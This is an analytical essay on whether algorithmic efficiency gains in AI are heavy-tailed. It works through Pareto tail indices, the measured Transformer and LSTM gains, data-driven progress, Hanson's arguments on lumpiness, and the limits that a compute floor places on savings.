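|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 11 | 69 | 63 |
| 0.87 | 2.5 | 33 | 130 |
| 1.22 | 0.2 | 16 | 266 |

When progress is measured in orders of magnitude, its random variation shrinks relative to the total as improvements accumulate. With α = 0.65, the total for 1,000 improvements has a standard deviation of about 7 orders of magnitude, a tenth of its expected value. The forecast also stays finite when α is uncertain, as long as the estimate of α uses at least two tail cases.

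But all three totals are far larger than anything in the historical record. A thousand improvements of 1% each would multiply to a gain of about 21,000 times. That is nearly the whole gain that Ho and others estimated, so larger improvements could have added almost nothing. Either researchers found far fewer than 1,000 independent improvements of this size, or most of them did not multiply.

The result is very different if the number of orders of magnitude itself follows a Pareto distribution. A 1% improvement is 0.0043 orders of magnitude, so the chance that a gain exceeds ℓ orders of magnitude is (0.0043/ℓ)^α. The next table compares the two assumptions for 1,000 improvements.

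| Pareto quantity | α | Expected number above elevenfold | Expected number above a millionfold | Typical largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional gain g | 0.65 | 11 | 0.006 | 410-fold |
| Proportional gain g | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 29-fold |
| Proportional gain g | 1.22 | 0.2 | 0.0000002 | 4-fold |
| Orders of magnitude | 0.65 | 28 | 9 | 10^178-fold |
| Orders of magnitude | 0.87 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 10^12-fold |
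| Orders of magnitude | 1.22 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 17-fold |

A single discovery can outweigh everything else in the field, even on a logarithmic scale, if the orders of magnitude gained follow a Pareto distribution with an index at or below one. If the gain factor g follows that distribution instead, one discovery can dominate only when gains are measured as raw factors. A tail index for algorithmic gains is therefore meaningless unless we know whether it applies to the factors or to their orders of magnitude.

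### From money to computation

The published indices are for monetary value, which does not convert automatically into either unit. Suppose a developer spends a sum S on a training run and uses an improvement only to make the same model for less. The saving is S × g/(1+g), so a tenfold gain saves 90% of the budget and a hundredfold gain saves 99%. Because the saving can never exceed S, its mean is finite however heavy the tail of g is.

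Developers usually keep spending and train a better model instead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this with "effective compute", the actual computation multiplied by the efficiency gain. Suppose a model's value in money is proportional to effective compute raised to a power c. If the values of improvements have a Pareto tail with index α, the efficiency gain has a tail index of cα. For an α of 0.87, that index is 0.44 if c is one half and 1.74 if c is two. If value instead rises in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude gained, a Pareto tail in money implies a Pareto tail in orders of magnitude with the same index.

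The values of patents and licences contain no information about c. They also depend on market size, because a 1% improvement to a product with enormous sales can earn more than a tenfold improvement to one that sells little. The heavy tail of royalties could therefore come largely from differences in market size, which have no counterpart in a measure of computation. Finding out whether algorithmic gains have a similar tail requires measuring them directly.

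### Measured gains in language models

The most detailed measurements are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold estimate by testing individual innovations. They started with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind current language models. In each test they replaced one component with an older alternative and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. They then compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

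Gundlach and colleagues also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. For innovations that were hard to test at small scale, they took estimates from other studies. The table lists their main results.

| Innovation | Gain at small scale | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 | assumed the same |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 | assumed the same |
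| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 | assumed the same |
| AdamW optimiser in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 | assumed the same |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 | assumed the same |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word | about 2 (other studies) | assumed the same |
| "Chinchilla" balance between model size and data | not measured | 3.7 |
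| LSTM to Transformer | about 6 | 352 |

Algorithmic gains are very unequal in size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, at the computation typical of notable models in 2023. The change to Transformers accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla rule for another 16%. Everything else together contributes a factor of 2.6.

That factor is smaller than the product of the individual gains because the improvements overlap. Four newer components would have made the Transformer 3.55 times as efficient if their separate gains multiplied, but together they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than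 the original Model T, so the test exaggerates the value of the modern engine. Separately measured gains therefore overstate the individual draws, by amounts that differ between innovations.

#### Gains that grow with scale

The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation used in training. Gundlach and colleagues found that, after subtracting the loss that no model could avoid, the Transformer's loss is proportional to C^(-0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(-0.067), where C is the number of training operations. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs a number proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is the LSTM's operations divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies it by about 2.4.

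In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolation gave about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. But the newer Transformer components and the choice of optimiser had nearly the same effect at every scale tested.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 scale is about 10^22. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In an earlier version of the paper, the total for the same years was 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

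#### Why these cases cannot fix the tail index

Applying the Hill estimator to the gains in the table illustrates the difficulty. The calculation below uses the gain from rotary position encoding as the threshold, which leaves four larger gains at small scale and five at 2023 scale. The intervals assume an exact Pareto tail and use the gamma distribution that follows from it. Gundlach and colleagues did not make these estimates.

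| Scale | Index of g | 95% interval | Index of orders of magnitude | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.92 | 0.25 to 2.02 | 1.29 | 0.35 to 2.82 |
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.29 to 1.84 |

The estimated tail index for nearly the same innovations is 0.92 or 0.48 depending on the scale, and 0.48 or 0.90 depending on the unit. Only one estimate has an interval entirely below one, and that interval relies on an extrapolated figure for the Transformer. Without the Transformer, the 0.48 estimate would rise to 1.07.

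The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the innovations as a random sample. Gundlach and colleagues chose techniques that had become important enough to test, and nobody has counted the many small improvements and failures these came from. The assumed mixture-of-experts gain may also be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20.

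The Transformer's gain offers a rough way to compare the two units. If g were Pareto with an index of 0.65, about 63 improvements would produce the 22,000-fold total, and the chance that at least one of them reached 352-fold would be about 7%. If orders of magnitude were Pareto with the same index, the chance for the same number of improvements would be 63%. This slightly favours the heavier-tailed assumption, that orders of magnitude are Pareto. At the 77-fold gain estimated for 2017, the 7% rises to 17%.

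### Progress from data

Better training data may explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency rises tenfold per year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs look fairly similar. Epoch says the best argument for the role of data is in Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and adds that companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

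Distillation, a technique that depends on data, has produced a large gain in a single step. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much computation to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it was possible only because the larger model had already been trained. If the computation for that training is included, the first distilled model saves nothing.

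Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the gains from better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on different collections of text is not comparable. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

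These gains multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han also report a joint gain of 1.57-fold per year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years. Progress was also uneven. For example, a collection of text called the Pile did much worse than its predecessor, probably because the benchmarks did not reward its scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. A Pareto distribution of gains cannot represent such steps backwards, and whether a change counts as a step backwards depends on the test.

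Neither set of experiments covers reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks after its initial training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training computation, though it also made the models more expensive to run. That gain would be one of the largest on record, but a list based only on loss would omit it.

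### What annual rates reveal

Epoch AI found published estimates of the overall pace of algorithmic gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year, and gives its own 80% range as 2-fold to 50-fold. Some estimates came from fitting a line to a handful of models that had reached the same capability, and one such line implied 30,000-fold per year. Epoch AI recommends using the median of these lines. An average would depend almost entirely on the outliers.

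Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* supports a broader method that combines the trend in leading models' capabilities with data on their training computation, and attributes the improvement that computation doesn't explain to software. Ho and others, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated a gain of about sixfold per year. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to results that outsiders can't see, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities.

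These findings show that software progress is fast, but not how unequal the individual improvements are. A sixfold annual gain could come from a single discovery or from 180 compounding improvements of 1% each. Even a complete series of yearly gains would be too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

The largest recent gains may also be missing from public lists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. A company has the strongest reason to hide its most valuable methods, and leaving the largest gains out of the data would make the estimated tail index too high.

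### Evidence on large jumps

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AI progress is unlikely to come in a few large lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. As further evidence, he says that academic progress measured by citations is not lumpy in any field. Citations are weak evidence here because patent citations have a much thinner tail than patent values appear to have.

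After AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human, others took its success as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that one large gain should barely change the estimated distribution of gains, just as one large earthquake barely changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. Two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

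The comparison works only if the distribution is already well known. Seismologists have long records of earthquakes, so one more has little effect on their estimate of α. Omitting the Transformer from the five gains above raises the index from 0.48 to 1.07. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a well-supported estimate, but no such estimate exists for algorithmic gains.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a broader historical search, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each contributed more progress than another century on the previous trend would have. These events show that very large single gains occur in technology. The project was looking for such cases, so its results do not show how common they are. A jump relative to a slow trend may also be small in absolute terms.

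### Whether future gains are fresh draws

The inference assumes that researchers keep drawing from one fixed distribution, so an improvement that triples efficiency today would still triple it two years from now. Forethought contrasts this with a world in which more computation opens new pools of improvements while researchers gradually exhaust the old ones. In that world, an improvement that triples efficiency today might increase it a hundredfold later.

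Suppose that each improvement gives a gain of (C/C₀)^δ, where C₀ is the scale at which it makes no difference and δ varies between improvements. If δ has an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance that a gain exceeds x is

P(gain > x) = x^(-λ/ln(C/C₀)).

The gains are then Pareto, with a tail index inversely proportional to the logarithm of C/C₀. If the index is 2 when C is a thousand times C₀, it is 1 at a million times and 0.67 at a billion times. The same discoveries would therefore have a finite mean gain at small scale and an infinite one at large scale. The index also fell as companies aged among the start-ups that Scherer and colleagues followed. This model is only an illustration, and no evidence supports its assumption that δ is exponential, but it shows why an index estimated at one scale may not apply at another.

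Efficiency gains that grow with scale can also look like new draws. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who recorded each year's growth relative to LSTMs as a new improvement would be counting the same old discovery repeatedly.

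How much this matters depends on the time between measurements. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare each new model with methods from only a year or so earlier. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations and another, a year later, with 3 × 10^25. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tested the new methods at the old scale, the gain might be 2.5-fold. The difference comes from scale, and over a single year it is modest. Companies could publish gains calculated at a fixed scale, which would give much better data for estimating α.

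Earlier gains also make later ones possible. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because better data had made them good enough to earn some reward at the start. Such links mean that discoveries are not independent, and make a long run of small gains or a cluster of large ones more likely.

Forethought points out that as the pool of available improvements changes, future progress becomes less like past progress, but not necessarily slower. If computation stops growing, past rates of progress overstate future ones, because part of each past gain came from growth in scale. But the improvements available at 10^32 operations might be far larger or more numerous than those at today's scale. In either case, past gains are a weak guide to future ones, whatever their tail index.

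### Limits on savings

Algorithmic improvements can reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability only so far. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, according to which most of its frontier models were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. Even if a single operation could produce the same model, improvements could save at most 26 orders of magnitude. The real minimum must be far higher. If the capability requires a model with 100 billion parameters, and training has to set each parameter at least once, training takes at least 10^11 operations and the total saving is at most 15 orders of magnitude.

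For proportional gains with α = 0.65, the mean again depends heavily on the largest gain allowed. With a minimum gain of 1%, the mean of g is 2.3 if no gain can exceed ten-thousandfold and 59 if the limit is a hundred-millionfold. When gains are measured in orders of magnitude, the average differs by less than 1% between the two limits.

The floor limits the total gain much sooner than it limits any single gain. At 0.069 orders of magnitude per improvement, about 220 improvements would use up 15 orders of magnitude. Each gain also leaves less room for the next, so gains at a fixed capability cannot remain independent draws indefinitely. If orders of magnitude followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.65, between three and four of every 1,000 improvements would each save more than 26 orders of magnitude, which is impossible. That distribution can describe gains at a fixed capability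 only if it has a firm upper limit, which makes its mean finite.

But developers rarely stay at a fixed capability. They use the computation they save to train better models, and the computation an old method would need to match those models can keep growing. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making large amounts of computation usable, since older designs become unstable or run out of memory as they grow.

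In the extreme case, the old method can never match the new method's performance with any amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-efficiency gain is then undefined, or informally infinite. Including one such case would make the average gain infinite, even if every other gain were small and even if gains were averaged in orders of magnitude. This would result from measuring gains against the old method and would not be evidence of a Pareto tail. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem in their small-scale tests by comparing methods at a loss they could all reach, but at that loss the Transformer's gain is only about sixfold.
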